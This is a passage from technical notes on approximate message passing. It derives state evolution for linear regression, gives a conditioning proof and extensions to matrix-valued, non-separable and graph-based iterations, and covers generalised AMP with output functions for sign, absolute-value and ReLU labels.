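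The theorem controls only averages over the coordinates, so it does not bound the largest of the $d$ errors, and a vanishing fraction of the coordinates could behave quite differently. Bayati and Montanari do show that a few coordinates picked at random behave like independent copies of the scalar channel. The theorem also fixes $t$ before $d$ grows, so it does not establish how large $d$ must be for a given number of steps. It does not cover data matrices that are not Gaussian.

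### The recursion for linear regression

Write $E_t = |w^t - w^*|^2/d$ for the squared error per weight at step $t$. State evolution is the pair of equations

$$\tau_t^2 = \frac{\Delta + E_t}{\alpha}, \qquad E_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\eta_t(W+\tau_t Z) - W\big)^2\Big].$$

Substituting one into the other gives a recursion for a single number,

$$\tau_{t+1}^2 = \frac1\alpha\Big(\Delta + \mathbb{E}\big[(\eta_t(W+\tau_t Z)-W)^2\big]\Big),$$

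which starts from $\tau_0^2 = (\Delta+\rho)/\alpha$ when $w^0 = 0$.

The quickest derivation is a pretence. Suppose that at every step someone replaces $X$ by a new independent matrix $X(t)$, recomputes the labels as $y^t = X(t)w^* + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the vector of label noise, and drops the Onsager term. The reading is then

$$R^t = w^* + \frac1\alpha X(t)^\top\varepsilon + \Big(I - \frac1\alpha X(t)^\top X(t)\Big)(w^t - w^*).$$

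Each coordinate of the second term is a sum of $n$ products, each with variance $\Delta/d$, divided by $\alpha$, so its variance is $n\Delta/(d\alpha^2) = \Delta/\alpha$. In the third term, the off-diagonal entries of the matrix in brackets have mean zero and variance $1/(\alpha d)$, and the diagonal entries are negligible. The vector $w^t - w^*$ has squared length $dE_t$ and is independent of $X(t)$, so each coordinate of the product has variance $E_t/\alpha$. The two terms are close to Gaussian and uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $(\Delta+E_t)/\alpha$.

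When the algorithm estimates one weight, its errors in all the other weights act like extra label noise, which raises the noise variance from $\Delta$ to $\Delta + E_t$. Averaging over the $\alpha$ labels per weight reduces this noise.

In the recursion, a smaller error at one step means less noise at the next, and a good denoiser does better on less noisy readings. The denoiser should therefore minimise the error at every step, and the posterior mean does so when the prior is known. Bayati and Montanari conclude that this choice achieves the smallest mean squared error among algorithms of this form. With it, $m_t = q_t$ and $E_t = \rho - m_t$, and the signal-to-noise ratio of the readings is $r_t = 1/\tau_t^2 = \alpha/(\Delta + E_t)$. Belief propagation gave the same expression, with the average posterior variance $V$ in place of $E_t$.

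The recursion does not require the best denoiser. It holds for soft thresholding with any threshold, and for $\eta(R) = \tanh(\beta R)$ with any finite $\beta$, whether or not $\beta$ matches the noise. The theorem does not cover the limit $\beta\to\infty$, where the denoiser becomes the sign function, which jumps at zero.

### A worked example

Let the prior be Gaussian with variance 1, and take $\alpha = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.2$. The posterior mean multiplies each reading by $\lambda_t = 1/(1+\tau_t^2)$ and leaves an error of $\tau_t^2/(1+\tau_t^2)$, so the recursion becomes

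$$E_{t+1} = \frac{\Delta+E_t}{\alpha+\Delta+E_t} = \frac{0.2+E_t}{2.2+E_t}.$$

Starting from $w^0 = 0$, the error is $E_0 = 1$, and the first step gives $1.2/3.2 = 0.375$.

| Step $t$ | Error $E_t$ | Noise variance $\tau_t^2$ | Overlap $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.288 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.212 | 0.777 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.187 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.842 |
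| limit | 0.148 | 0.174 | 0.852 |

Setting $E_{t+1} = E_t = E$ gives the quadratic $E^2 + 1.2E - 0.2 = 0$, whose positive root is 0.148. Near this limit, each step shrinks the remaining gap to about 36% of its previous size, so a dozen steps are enough for most purposes.

Ridge regression provides an independent check. It minimises $|y-Xw|^2 + \Delta|w|^2$, and when the prior is Gaussian with variance 1 its solution is the posterior mean, so no estimator has a smaller expected squared error. AMP ends at the same estimate. At a fixed point, as in the LASSO calculation, $v = (y-Xw)/(1-b)$, now with $b = \lambda/\alpha$. The line $w = \lambda(w + \frac1\alpha X^\top v)$ rearranges to $X^\top v = \alpha\tau^2 w$, because $(1-\lambda)/\lambda = \tau^2$. Combining the two,

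$$X^\top(y-Xw) = (\alpha\tau^2 - \lambda\tau^2)\,w = \big((\Delta+E) - E\big)\,w = \Delta w,$$

which is the equation that the ridge solution satisfies.

State evolution also gives the correct error for ridge regression, which is the average of $\Delta/(\Delta+\ell)$ over the eigenvalues $\ell$ of $X^\top X$. Tse and Hanly, and Verdú and Shamai, computed this error in 1999 from the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the distribution of those eigenvalues for large random matrices. Bayati and Montanari point out that the 1999 formula coincides with the fixed point of state evolution. They also derive the Marchenko-Pastur law from state evolution, because knowing the error for every value of $\Delta$ determines the eigenvalue distribution.

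The same eigenvalues can be used to check the recursion before it converges. With a linear denoiser, $w^2$ is a polynomial in $X^\top X/\alpha$ applied to $X^\top y$, so its error depends only on the average powers of the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 2$, the averages of the first four powers are 1, 1.5, 2.75 and 5.625. These give $w^2$ an error of 0.223 with the Onsager term, as state evolution predicts, and 0.318 without it. The iteration diverges if continued without the term, because the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/\alpha$ is about 2.9 and each later step multiplies the error in that direction by roughly $0.85\times(1-2.9) \approx -1.6$.

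Changing the prior changes only the scalar function in the recursion. If the weights are $\pm1$ instead, with the same $\alpha$ and $\Delta$, the denoiser is $\tanh(r_tR)$ and the error is $E_{t+1} = 1-\mathbb{E}\tanh(r_t+\sqrt{r_t}\,Z)$, which is at most $e^{-r_t/2}$. Iterating that bound from $E_0 = 1$ shows that the error falls below 0.01. Knowing the weights are binary therefore cuts the final error by a factor of more than fourteen.

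### Why one matrix is enough: the conditioning proof

The derivation with fresh matrices fails for the real algorithm because $w^t$ depends on $X$. The proof handles this dependence with Bolthausen's method, which describes the matrix given the iterates because the reverse is hard.

The argument is simplest for the earlier symmetric iteration without labels, $x^{t+1} = Af(x^t) - b_tf(x^{t-1})$. The diagonal entries of $A$ now have variance $2/d$, which makes no difference in the limit. We write $f^t$ for the vector $f(x^t)$.

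**The first step.** As before, $x^1 = Af^0$ has Gaussian coordinates, with variance $\kappa_1 = |f^0|^2/d$.

**What remains random.** After the first step the iteration has used $A$ only through the product $Af^0 = x^1$, which amounts to $d$ linear measurements of the entries of $A$. For jointly Gaussian variables, whatever is uncorrelated with the measurements is also independent of them. Let $P$ be the projection onto the direction of $f^0$ and $P_\perp = I-P$. Then

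$$A = (PA + AP - PAP) + P_\perp A P_\perp.$$

The bracket depends only on $f^0$ and $x^1$. The last term is independent of $x^1$, so given the past it has the same distribution as $P_\perp\tilde AP_\perp$, where $\tilde A$ is an independent copy of $A$. Given the past, $A$ is therefore a fixed part plus a fresh Gaussian part.

**The second step.** Multiplying this decomposition by $f^1 = f(x^1)$ gives

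$$Af^1 \approx P_\perp\tilde A P_\perp f^1 + \frac{f^0\cdot f^1}{|f^0|^2}\,x^1 + \frac{x^1\cdot f^1}{|f^0|^2}\,f^0.$$

A fourth term, from $PAP$, vanishes as $d$ grows because $f^0\cdot Af^0$ is much smaller than $|f^0|^2$. The first two terms are Gaussian. The third points along the old vector $f^0$, so it is not noise.

The coefficient of the third term follows from Stein's lemma, an integration by parts showing that $\mathbb{E}[Zg(Z)] = \mathbb{E}[g'(Z)]$ for a standard Gaussian $Z$. The coordinates of $x^1$ are Gaussian with variance $\kappa_1$, so $x^1\cdot f(x^1)/d$ tends to $\kappa_1$ times the mean slope of $f$. Dividing by $|f^0|^2/d = \kappa_1$ leaves the mean slope, $b_1$. The third term is therefore $b_1f^0$, which the Onsager term subtracts.

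**The variance.** What is left is

$$x^2 \approx \beta x^1 + \tilde A f^1_\perp, \qquad \beta = \frac{f^0\cdot f^1}{|f^0|^2},$$

where $f^1_\perp = P_\perp f^1$ is the part of $f^1$ at right angles to $f^0$. The two terms are independent, and their variances are $\beta^2|f^0|^2/d$ and $|f^1_\perp|^2/d$. By Pythagoras' theorem these add up to $|f^1|^2/d$, which is the variance that a completely fresh matrix would have produced.

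**Later steps.** At step $t$ the past consists of the products $Af^s = x^{s+1} + b_sf^{s-1}$ for all $s<t$. Split $f^t$ into a combination of earlier vectors, $\sum_s\beta_sf^s$, and a remainder $f^t_\perp$ at right angles to all of them. Three contributions to $Af^t$ follow:

- The fresh part of the matrix, acting on $f^t_\perp$, gives new Gaussian noise.
- The products already computed give $\sum_s\beta_s(x^{s+1} + b_sf^{s-1})$.
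- The fixed part of the matrix, acting on $f^t_\perp$, gives a combination of the old vectors $f^s$. Stein's lemma, applied to each inner product $x^{s+1}\cdot f^t_\perp$, shows that this combination is $b_tf^{t-1} - \sum_s\beta_sb_sf^{s-1}$.

The sums over $b_sf^{s-1}$ cancel. The only non-Gaussian term left is $b_tf^{t-1}$, which the algorithm subtracts. One correction per step is therefore enough, however many steps came before. By induction, $x^{t+1}$ is Gaussian with variance $|f^t|^2/d$.

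Treating the matrix as freshly drawn at each step gives the exact distribution of each iterate alone, but the wrong joint distribution across steps. With fresh matrices, $x^1$ and $x^2$ would be independent, whereas here their corresponding coordinates have covariance $f^0\cdot f^1/d$. The full form of state evolution tracks the covariance between every pair of steps $s+1$ and $t+1$, which is $f^s\cdot f^t/d$. These covariances are needed to show that the iterates themselves converge, which is a stronger statement than convergence of their error. *An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations* uses them to prove its convergence theorem. Under the theorem's temperature condition, the overlap between successive iterates rises to $q$, which is also their squared length per coordinate, so the distance between them goes to zero.

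Two changes carry the proof over to linear regression. One is that the matrix is rectangular, so each step of AMP uses it twice, once as $X$ and once as $X^\top$, and the proof conditions on the past before each use. The other is that the labels depend on $X$ through $Xw^*$. Bayati and Montanari remove this dependence by following errors instead of estimates. With $e^t = w^t - w^*$, the first line of AMP becomes

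$$v^t = \varepsilon - Xe^t + b_tv^{t-1},$$

in which the labels no longer appear. Nobody could run this version, because its starting point is $e^0 = -w^*$, but it produces the same numbers as AMP and has the form that the conditioning argument needs.

Gaussian matrices are essential to the argument, since for other distributions an uncorrelated remainder need not be independent. The argument also needs the vectors $f^0,\dots,f^{t-1}$ to stay linearly independent, or the projections become unstable. Bayati and Montanari show that they do when $f$ acts on each coordinate separately and is not constant. Berthier, Montanari and Nguyen (2017), in *State Evolution for Approximate Message Passing with Non-Separable Functions*, shorten the proof by defining a second algorithm, Long AMP, whose update is

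$$h^{t+1} = P_\perp AP_\perp f(h^t) + \sum_s\beta_sh^{s+1}.$$

This recursion comes from the conditioning argument. Its iterates are easy to analyse because each step applies only the part of the matrix that earlier steps have not used. It remains to show that the iterates of ordinary AMP stay close to these.

### Several weight vectors at once

A neural network with $k$ hidden units has $k$ weight vectors, and each label depends on all of them together. AMP then needs iterates that are $d\times k$ matrices, with $k$ fixed as $d$ grows. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *State Evolution for General Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, prove state evolution for this case. The function $f$ now takes a row of $k$ numbers to another row of $k$ numbers. The Onsager coefficient becomes a $k\times k$ matrix, the average of the Jacobian of $f$ over the rows, and the variance becomes a $k\times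 k$ covariance matrix with the recursion

$$\Sigma^{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)f(G)^\top\big], \qquad G\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma^t).$$

Regression with $k$ labels per input, one for each weight vector, is the simplest example with hidden weights. Let $\mathcal E_t$ be the $k\times k$ matrix whose entry $(a,b)$ is $(w^t_a-w^*_a)\cdot(w^t_b-w^*_b)/d$. For each input coordinate, the denoiser receives the row of $k$ true weights plus Gaussian noise with covariance $(\Delta I+\mathcal E_t)/\alpha$. If these $k$ weights are dependent under the prior, the denoiser can use all $k$ noisy values to estimate each weight. The overlap is also a $k\times k$ matrix, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much the estimate of one weight vector aligns with a different true weight vector.

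The theorem also allows the rows to be split into a fixed number of groups, each with its own function, so it covers data matrices whose blocks have different variances. One application is *spatial coupling*, a design for compressed sensing in which the large entries of the matrix lie in a band around the diagonal. Javanmard, Montanari and Donoho had shown that AMP with such matrices recovers sparse weights from as few labels as information theory allows, assuming that state evolution holds, and the 2013 theorem proved this assumption.

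### Denoisers that look at the whole vector

So far, the denoiser has estimated each weight from only its own reading or row of readings. This ignores useful information when the weights depend on one another, as the pixels of an image do. A *non-separable* denoiser estimates all the weights together from the whole vector of readings. Several groups used such denoisers in AMP with good results before there was a general theorem for them.

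Berthier and colleagues prove that state evolution still holds for Gaussian matrices. The denoisers must be Lipschitz as functions of the whole vector, with a constant that does not grow with $d$. The noise equation $\tau_t^2 = (\Delta+E_t)/\alpha$ stays the same, and the error becomes

$$E_{t+1} = \lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta_t(w^*+\tau_tZ)-w^*\big|^2,$$

where $Z$ is now a vector of $d$ independent Gaussians. The recursion still runs on one number, but each step requires the performance of the denoiser on a $d$-dimensional problem. In practice one adds artificial noise to a typical $w^*$, applies the denoiser and measures the error. The theorem has to assume that limits of this kind exist, because there is no longer a scalar prior to guarantee them.

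The proof has to handle a problem that does not arise when the functions act coordinatewise. A non-separable function can send every input into the same low-dimensional space, and the vectors $f^0, f^1,\dots$ then become linearly dependent. Berthier and colleagues restore independence by adding a small random vector to the output of each function. They then show that both AMP and its state evolution change continuously as the added vectors shrink to zero.

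The Onsager coefficient requires the sum of the partial derivatives $\partial\eta_i/\partial R_i$, which may have no usable formula. Berthier and colleagues estimate this sum with a method from earlier work on AMP for images. They draw a Gaussian vector $g$, perturb the readings by a tiny multiple $\epsilon g$, and compute $g\cdot(\eta(R+\epsilon g)-\eta(R))/\epsilon$. In high dimension, one or a few draws give an accurate value. They also prove that state evolution still holds when the coefficient is replaced by any consistent estimate. In the symmetric iteration, for example, $x^t\cdot f(x^t)/|x^t|^2$ is such an estimate, by the same use of Stein's lemma as in the conditioning proof.

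Two experiments tested the prediction. The first recovered an image of $170\times170$ pixels from half as many measurements as pixels, using a denoiser that averages similar patches of the image. State evolution closely predicted the measured error at each step. The second recovered a square, low-rank matrix from 0.65 measurements per entry, using a denoiser that shrinks the singular values of its input. The prediction was already very accurate for $170\times170$ matrices of rank 17. The image test is more informative because its denoiser is not the posterior mean for any stated prior.

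The Lipschitz condition is enough only because the matrix is Gaussian. For other matrices, *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (2025) gives an example where the condition is not enough, because a non-separable function can satisfy it and still put very large values in a few coordinates.

### Iterations built on graphs

An AMP algorithm for a multilayer network passes information up and down through the matrices of all the layers. For a while, each new architecture needed its own state evolution, which physicists often derived heuristically. *Graph-based Approximate Message Passing Iterations* (Gerbelot and Berthier, 2021) replaces these separate derivations with one theorem.

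Their construction starts from a small graph. Each node stands for a space of vectors, such as the weights or the labels, and each connection between two nodes stands for a random matrix. Each connection has two directions, one for the matrix and one for its transpose, and each direction $e$ carries its own iterate $x_e$. The update is

$$x_e^{t+1} = A_e\,g_e^t - b_e^t\,g_{\bar e}^{t-1},$$

where $\bar e$ is the reverse of $e$. The vector $g_e^t$ is a function of all the iterates that arrive at the node where $e$ begins, and $b_e^t$ is its average derivative with respect to one of them, $x_{\bar e}^t$. The correction therefore concerns only the signal that went out along a connection and came straight back.

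Familiar algorithms correspond to small graphs. The symmetric iteration has one node with a loop, and linear regression has two nodes, one for the $d$ weights and one for the $n$ labels. A multi-layer network is a line with one node per layer, and the function at each middle node combines a message from the layer below with one from the layer above. One can also join graphs at a node, for example by attaching the line for a network to the loop for a matrix to recover a hidden vector from a noisy matrix when the vector is the output of a known random network.

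Gerbelot and Berthier prove that, for any such graph with independent Gaussian matrices, the iterates on all the connections behave like independent Gaussian vectors whose covariances follow a state evolution recursion. The proof combines the two previous extensions. It places the matrices as blocks inside one large symmetric Gaussian matrix and gives the iterate one column per direction. The algorithm then becomes a single symmetric, matrix-valued, non-separable AMP iteration. The blocks that correspond to no connection do not affect the iterates of interest.

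In the multi-layer case, the theorem assumes that the weight matrices are random and known and that the unknown is the network's input vector, so it does not describe a deep network that is learning its weights. In a teacher-student model, the teacher computes the labels with the same matrix $X$ that the algorithm then uses. Tracking errors instead of estimates solves this problem only when the labels are linear in $Xw^*$. For other output rules, the function at the label node depends on $X$ through $Xw^*$, and Gerbelot and Berthier supply additional lemmas that bring this dependence into the recursion.

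## Generalised approximate message passing for nonlinear outputs

AMP for linear regression corrects the weights with the residual $y - Xw$, which makes sense only when each label is a noisy copy of its weighted sum $z$. A sign label of $+1$ is equally compatible with $z = 0.1$ and $z = 10$, so subtracting a prediction from it does not measure an error. *Generalised approximate message passing* (GAMP) replaces the residual with an output function $g_{\rm out}$ of the label and the current prediction. Rangan (2010) introduced the name and the general form in *Generalized Approximate Message Passing for Estimation with Random Linear Mixing*. Marc Mézard had already derived the equations for the perceptron in 1989, and Kabashima and co-workers later published an algorithm for it with the correct iteration numbers. According to *Statistical physics of inference*, the Kabashima paper had little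 impact, for unknown reasons, and researchers in compressed sensing rediscovered many of its results.

### The output function

For each label, GAMP maintains a Gaussian belief about the weighted sum $z_\mu$, with mean $\omega_\mu$ and variance $V$. This belief rests on everything except the label $y_\mu$ itself. Bayes' rule then brings in the label, and the updated density of $z_\mu$ is proportional to $P_{\rm out}(y_\mu|z)\,e^{-(z-\omega_\mu)^2/2V}$. The output function is the resulting shift in the mean, divided by $V$:

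$$g_{\rm out}(\omega,y,V) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,|\,y,\omega,V]-\omega}{V}.$$

There is an equivalent form. Let $\mathcal Z(y;\omega,V)$ be the probability of the label under the current belief, which is the integral of $P_{\rm out}(y|z)$ against a Gaussian with mean $\omega$ and variance $V$. Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$g_{\rm out} = \partial_\omega \log \mathcal Z(y;\omega,V), \qquad -\partial_\omega g_{\rm out} = \frac1V\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[z\,|\,y,\omega,V]}{V}\Big).$$

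So $g_{\rm out}$ is the rate at which raising the prediction makes the observed label more probable, and its slope measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about $z$. Barbier and colleagues use $\sqrt V\,g_{\rm out}$ instead, which adds factors of $V$ to their formulas.

*Linear outputs.* With Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, the updated belief is a product of two Gaussians in $z$. Its mean is $\omega + \frac{V}{\Delta+V}(y-\omega)$, so

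$$g_{\rm out} = \frac{y-\omega}{\Delta+V}.$$

*Sign outputs.* The label is $y=\mathrm{sign}(z)$. Write $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The probability of the label is $\mathcal Z = \Phi(y\omega/\sqrt V)$, and differentiating its logarithm gives

$$g_{\rm out} = \frac{y}{\sqrt V}\,\frac{\phi(\omega/\sqrt V)}{\Phi(y\omega/\sqrt V)}.$$

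When $V=1$ and $y=+1$, a prediction of $\omega=2$ makes the label likely, so the correction is only 0.06. At $\omega=0$ the correction is 0.80. At $\omega=-2$, where the prediction is confident and wrong, it is 2.37, which moves the expected value of $z$ to 0.37, just across the boundary.

*Absolute-value outputs.* If $y=|z|$, then $z$ is either $y$ or $-y$. The belief gives these two values weights proportional to $e^{y\omega/V}$ and $e^{-y\omega/V}$, so the updated mean is $y\tanh(y\omega/V)$ and

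$$g_{\rm out} = \frac1V\Big(y\tanh\frac{y\omega}{V}-\omega\Big).$$

With $V=1$, $\omega=0.5$ and $y=1.5$, the expected value of $z$ moves from 0.5 to 0.95, short of 1.5 because $z=-1.5$ is still possible. If $\omega=0$, the correction is zero for any label.

The rectified linear unit $y=\max(0,z)$, common in neural networks, combines two of these cases. A positive label equals $z$, so $g_{\rm out}=(y-\omega)/V$. A label of zero means only that $z$ is negative, so the sign formula with $y=-1$ applies.

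For most other output rules, $g_{\rm out}$ has no closed formula and needs a numerical integral for each label at each step. *State-Evolution-based Score Matching for Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (Furudoi, Takahashi and Ochiai, 2026) replaces this integral with a trained neural network. The paper treats complex signals, but the method is easier to follow for real ones. Each training example starts with a prediction $\omega$, adds Gaussian noise $\sqrt V\xi$ to get $z$, and passes $z$ through the output rule to get $y$. The network learns to predict $\xi$ from $\omega$ and $y$. The best prediction is the conditional mean of $\xi$, which equals $\sqrt V\,g_{\rm out}$. Training only requires running the output rule forwards, so the rule can be a black box. The training data must have the distribution that GAMP would produce, which state evolution provides without running GAMP. The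 paper proves that, with ideal training, GAMP with the network performs asymptotically as well as GAMP with the exact function.

### The algorithm, line by line

Write $\eta(R;r)$ for the posterior mean of a weight in the scalar Gaussian channel with signal-to-noise ratio $r$, and $\eta'$ for its slope in $R$. For a prior with mean zero, start from $w^0=0$, $g^{-1}=0$ and $v^0_i=\rho$. Each step of GAMP is

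$$V^t = \frac1d\sum_i v^t_i, \qquad \omega^t = Xw^t - V^t g^{t-1},$$

$$g^t_\mu = g_{\rm out}(\omega^t_\mu,y_\mu,V^t), \qquad r^t = -\frac1d\sum_\mu \partial_\omega g_{\rm out}(\omega^t_\mu,y_\mu,V^t),$$

$$R^t = w^t + \frac1{r^t}X^\top g^t,$$

$$w^{t+1}_i = \eta(R^t_i;r^t), \qquad v^{t+1}_i = \frac{\eta'(R^t_i;r^t)}{r^t}.$$

These quantities have the following meanings:

- $v^t_i$ estimates the remaining variance of weight $i$, and $V^t$ is the average over the weights. Because the inputs have entries of variance $1/d$, $V^t$ is also the variance of $z_\mu$ around its prediction.
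- $\omega^t_\mu$ estimates $z_\mu$. The plain prediction $(Xw^t)_\mu$ already leans towards $y_\mu$, and the Onsager term $V^tg^{t-1}_\mu$ removes that lean.
- $g^t_\mu$ is the correction that label $\mu$ asks for.
- $r^t$ is the effective signal strength, the signal-to-noise ratio of the readings $R^t$. It adds up the information from all the labels about a single weight.
- $R^t$ is the vector of noisy weights, and $w^{t+1}$ is the new estimate.

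The derivation follows the one for linear regression, starting from belief propagation. Consider the message from label $\mu$ to weight $i$. The other weights contribute a Gaussian amount to $z_\mu$, with mean $\omega_{\mu\to i}$ and variance $V$, so the message is $\mathcal Z(y_\mu;\,\omega_{\mu\to i}+X_{\mu i}w_i,\,V)$. Since $X_{\mu i}$ has size $1/\sqrt d$, two terms of a Taylor expansion are enough:

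$$\log \mathcal Z \approx \text{const} + X_{\mu i}w_i\,g_{\mu\to i} + \tfrac12X_{\mu i}^2w_i^2\,\partial_\omega g_{\mu\to i}.$$

The sum over labels is quadratic in $w_i$, so together the labels act as a single Gaussian measurement of the weight, with precision $r=-\sum_\mu X_{\mu i}^2\,\partial_\omega g_\mu$ and centre $R_i = \frac1r\sum_\mu X_{\mu i}\,g_{\mu\to i}$. The remaining steps are the same as for linear outputs, with $g_\mu$ in place of the scaled residual. Putting weight $i$ back into the prediction adds $w_i$ to the centre, and the small differences between the messages that a weight sends to different labels add up to the Onsager term $Vg_\mu$.

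For linear outputs these lines reduce to AMP. The slope of $g_{\rm out}$ is $-1/(\Delta+V)$ for every label, so $r=\alpha/(\Delta+V)$. Define $v^t = y-\omega^t = (\Delta+V^t)\,g^t$. The line for $R$ becomes $R^t=w^t+\frac1\alpha X^\top v^t$, and the line for $\omega$ becomes

$$v^t = y - Xw^t + \frac{V^t}{\Delta+V^{t-1}}\,v^{t-1}.$$

Since $V^t$ is the average of $\eta'(R^{t-1}_i)$ divided by $r^{t-1}=\alpha/(\Delta+V^{t-1})$, the coefficient equals $\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac1d\sum_i\eta'(R^{t-1}_i)$. This is the $b_t$ of AMP.

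Rangan also gives a longer version that keeps a separate $V_\mu$ for each label and a separate $r_i$ for each weight. It needs four matrix multiplications per step instead of two, because it also multiplies by the squared entries of $X$, but it performed virtually the same as the shorter version in his simulations. Barbier and colleagues replace the slope in $r^t$ with a square, $r^t=\frac1d\sum_\mu (g^t_\mu)^2$, which agrees with the slope for large $d$ in the Bayes-optimal setting and is never negative.

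With absolute-value labels, GAMP stays at $w^0=0$ if it starts there, because nothing favours $w^*$ over $-w^*$. Every $\omega_\mu$ is zero, so every correction is zero. The signal strength also vanishes, because $-\partial_\omega g_{\rm out} = \frac1V(1-y^2/V)$ at $\omega=0$ and $y^2$ averages to $V$. In their experiments, Barbier and colleagues break the symmetry by giving the algorithm a very slightly asymmetric output rule. They also mention a spectral start, which takes the first estimate from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. Whether a small initial overlap then grows depends on $\alpha$, through a threshold derived in a later section.

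### State evolution for a learner with the wrong assumptions

State evolution still works when the learner runs GAMP with a prior or an output rule that differs from the teacher's, with separate equations for $m$ and $q$. At step $t$ the pairs $(z_\mu,\omega^t_\mu)$ behave like draws from a zero-mean joint Gaussian with variances $\rho$ and $q_t$ and covariance $m_t$. The teacher's output rule generates the label $y$ from $z$, and the learner's assumptions enter only through the functions $g_{\rm out}$ and $\eta$.

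The new ingredient is the way the labels carry the signal. Look at one coordinate of $X^\top g$, the sum $\sum_\mu X_{\mu i}\,g_\mu$. The entry $X_{\mu i}$ also moves $z_\mu$, by $X_{\mu i}w^*_i$, and so changes the label. The sum of these effects over all labels is $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\partial_z g_{\rm out}]\,w^*_i$, where the derivative acts through the label. The matching effect through $\omega_\mu$ disappears because GAMP adds $w^t$ back in the line for $R$. What remains is Gaussian noise of variance $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2]$. Three numbers therefore describe the readings:

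$$r_t=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\partial_\omega g_{\rm out}],\qquad A_t=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\partial_z g_{\rm out}],\qquad B_t=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2].$$

With $W$ a true weight and $Z$ an independent standard Gaussian, each reading behaves like

$$R=\frac{A_t}{r_t}\,W+\frac{\sqrt{B_t}}{r_t}\,Z,$$

and the recursion closes with

$$m_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}[W\eta(R;r_t)],\qquad q_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}[\eta(R;r_t)^2],\qquad V_{t+1}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\eta'(R;r_t)]}{r_t}.$$

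The true signal-to-noise ratio of the readings is $A_t^2/B_t$, while the learner's denoiser assumes $r_t$. If the two differ, the learner shrinks its estimates by the wrong amount.

The derivative $\partial_z$ is awkward for sign labels, which jump at $z=0$. Stein's lemma gives a form without it:

$$A_t=\frac\alpha\rho\Big(\mathbb{E}[z\,g_{\rm out}]-m_t\,\mathbb{E}[\partial_\omega g_{\rm out}]\Big).$$

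*Optimal Combination of Linear and Spectral Estimators for Generalized Linear Models* (2020) uses this form of the recursion and allows any sufficiently smooth functions in place of $g_{\rm out}$ and $\eta$.

Rangan presents these equations as a "Claim" with a sketched proof, and for the analysis replaces the algorithm's running variances with their predicted limits. A full proof is again difficult because the labels depend on $X$. *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (2021) warns that GAMP looks like a case of the ordinary theorem for rectangular matrices, but that applying the theorem gives the wrong limits. The theorem treats the labels as fixed in advance. In the formulas above, labels unrelated to $X$ would give $A_t=0$, so the readings would contain no information about $w^*$. To fix this, one runs an iteration with two columns, one holding $w^*$ and the other the estimate.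 The label is then an ordinary function of the row, and the covariance matrix of the two columns contains exactly $\rho$, $m$ and $q$.

Javanmard and Montanari state that their 2013 theorem for several weight vectors covers GAMP. Barbier and colleagues believed the result was true but still called it a claim in 2017, because the 2013 paper did not give the details. The 2021 tutorial states the result as a theorem and derives it from the matrix-valued version.

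Rangan's simulation compared two learners on a problem with 1,000 weights, 10% of them nonzero, and 500 labels generated by an S-shaped function with noise added afterwards. The matched learner used this function, while the mismatched learner replaced it with a straight line of the same slope at zero, which amounts to running AMP for linear regression. Over 100 runs, the matched learner's final squared error was more than 11 decibels lower, a factor of about twelve. State evolution predicted the median error to within 0.4 decibels for the matched learner and 0.2 for the mismatched one. It also predicted a slight rise in the mismatched learner's error after the seventh iteration. This is stronger evidence for the theory than a good match at convergence would be, since a rising error is easy to mistake for a numerical fault.

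### The Bayes-optimal form

When the learner knows the true prior and output rule, all three numbers are equal. The argument is by induction, starting from $m_t=q_t$ and $V_t=\rho-q_t$, which hold at $t=0$ for a prior with mean zero.

Under these conditions, $z$ given $\omega$ is Gaussian with mean $\omega$ and variance $V_t$, exactly as the learner believes, so $\mathcal Z(y;\omega,V_t)$ is the true probability of the label given the prediction. Two standard facts about the derivative of a log-probability then apply. Its average over labels is zero, and its mean square equals minus the average of its own derivative, a quantity that statisticians call the Fisher information. The second fact gives $B_t=r_t$. For $A_t$, note that the average of $z-\omega$ given the label is $V_tg_{\rm out}$ by definition, so $\mathbb{E}[z\,g_{\rm out}]=V_t\,\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2]$. Hence

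$$A_t = \frac{V_t r_t+q_t r_t}{\rho}=r_t.$$

The reading is therefore $R=W+Z/\sqrt{r_t}$, the plain scalar Gaussian channel, and the next estimate is a true posterior mean. Its overlap equals its self-overlap, and its remaining variance is $\rho-q_{t+1}$, which completes the induction. State evolution is now a pair of equations:

$$r_t=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_{\rm out}(\omega,y,\rho-q_t)^2\big],\qquad q_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\eta(W+Z/\sqrt{r_t}\,;r_t)\big],$$

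where $\omega$ has variance $q_t$. The first equation depends only on the output rule and $\alpha$, and the second only on the prior. Barbier and colleagues show that each right-hand side is the derivative of a convex function, so a larger overlap gives a larger signal strength and vice versa. Starting from $q_0=0$, the overlap can therefore never fall, unlike in Rangan's mismatched example.

The quantity $r_0$ measures how informative the labels are before the learner knows anything about the weights. When $\rho=1$, the ratio $r_0/\alpha$ is 1 for noiseless linear labels, 0.82 for rectified linear labels, $2/\pi\approx0.64$ for sign labels and 0 for absolute-value labels. For linear outputs with noise, the first equation reduces to the one in the previous section.

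### Sign labels with as many samples as weights

Suppose each output is a sign, the prior is Gaussian with variance 1, and $\alpha=1$. Initially $\omega=0$ and $V=1$, so $g_{\rm out}=y\,\phi(0)/\Phi(0)=0.80\,y$ and $r_0=2/\pi=0.637$. For a Gaussian prior $q=r/(1+r)$, which gives $q_1=0.389$. The arccosine formula for classification error then gives $\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{0.389}=0.286$, so after one step the estimate mislabels about 29% of new inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

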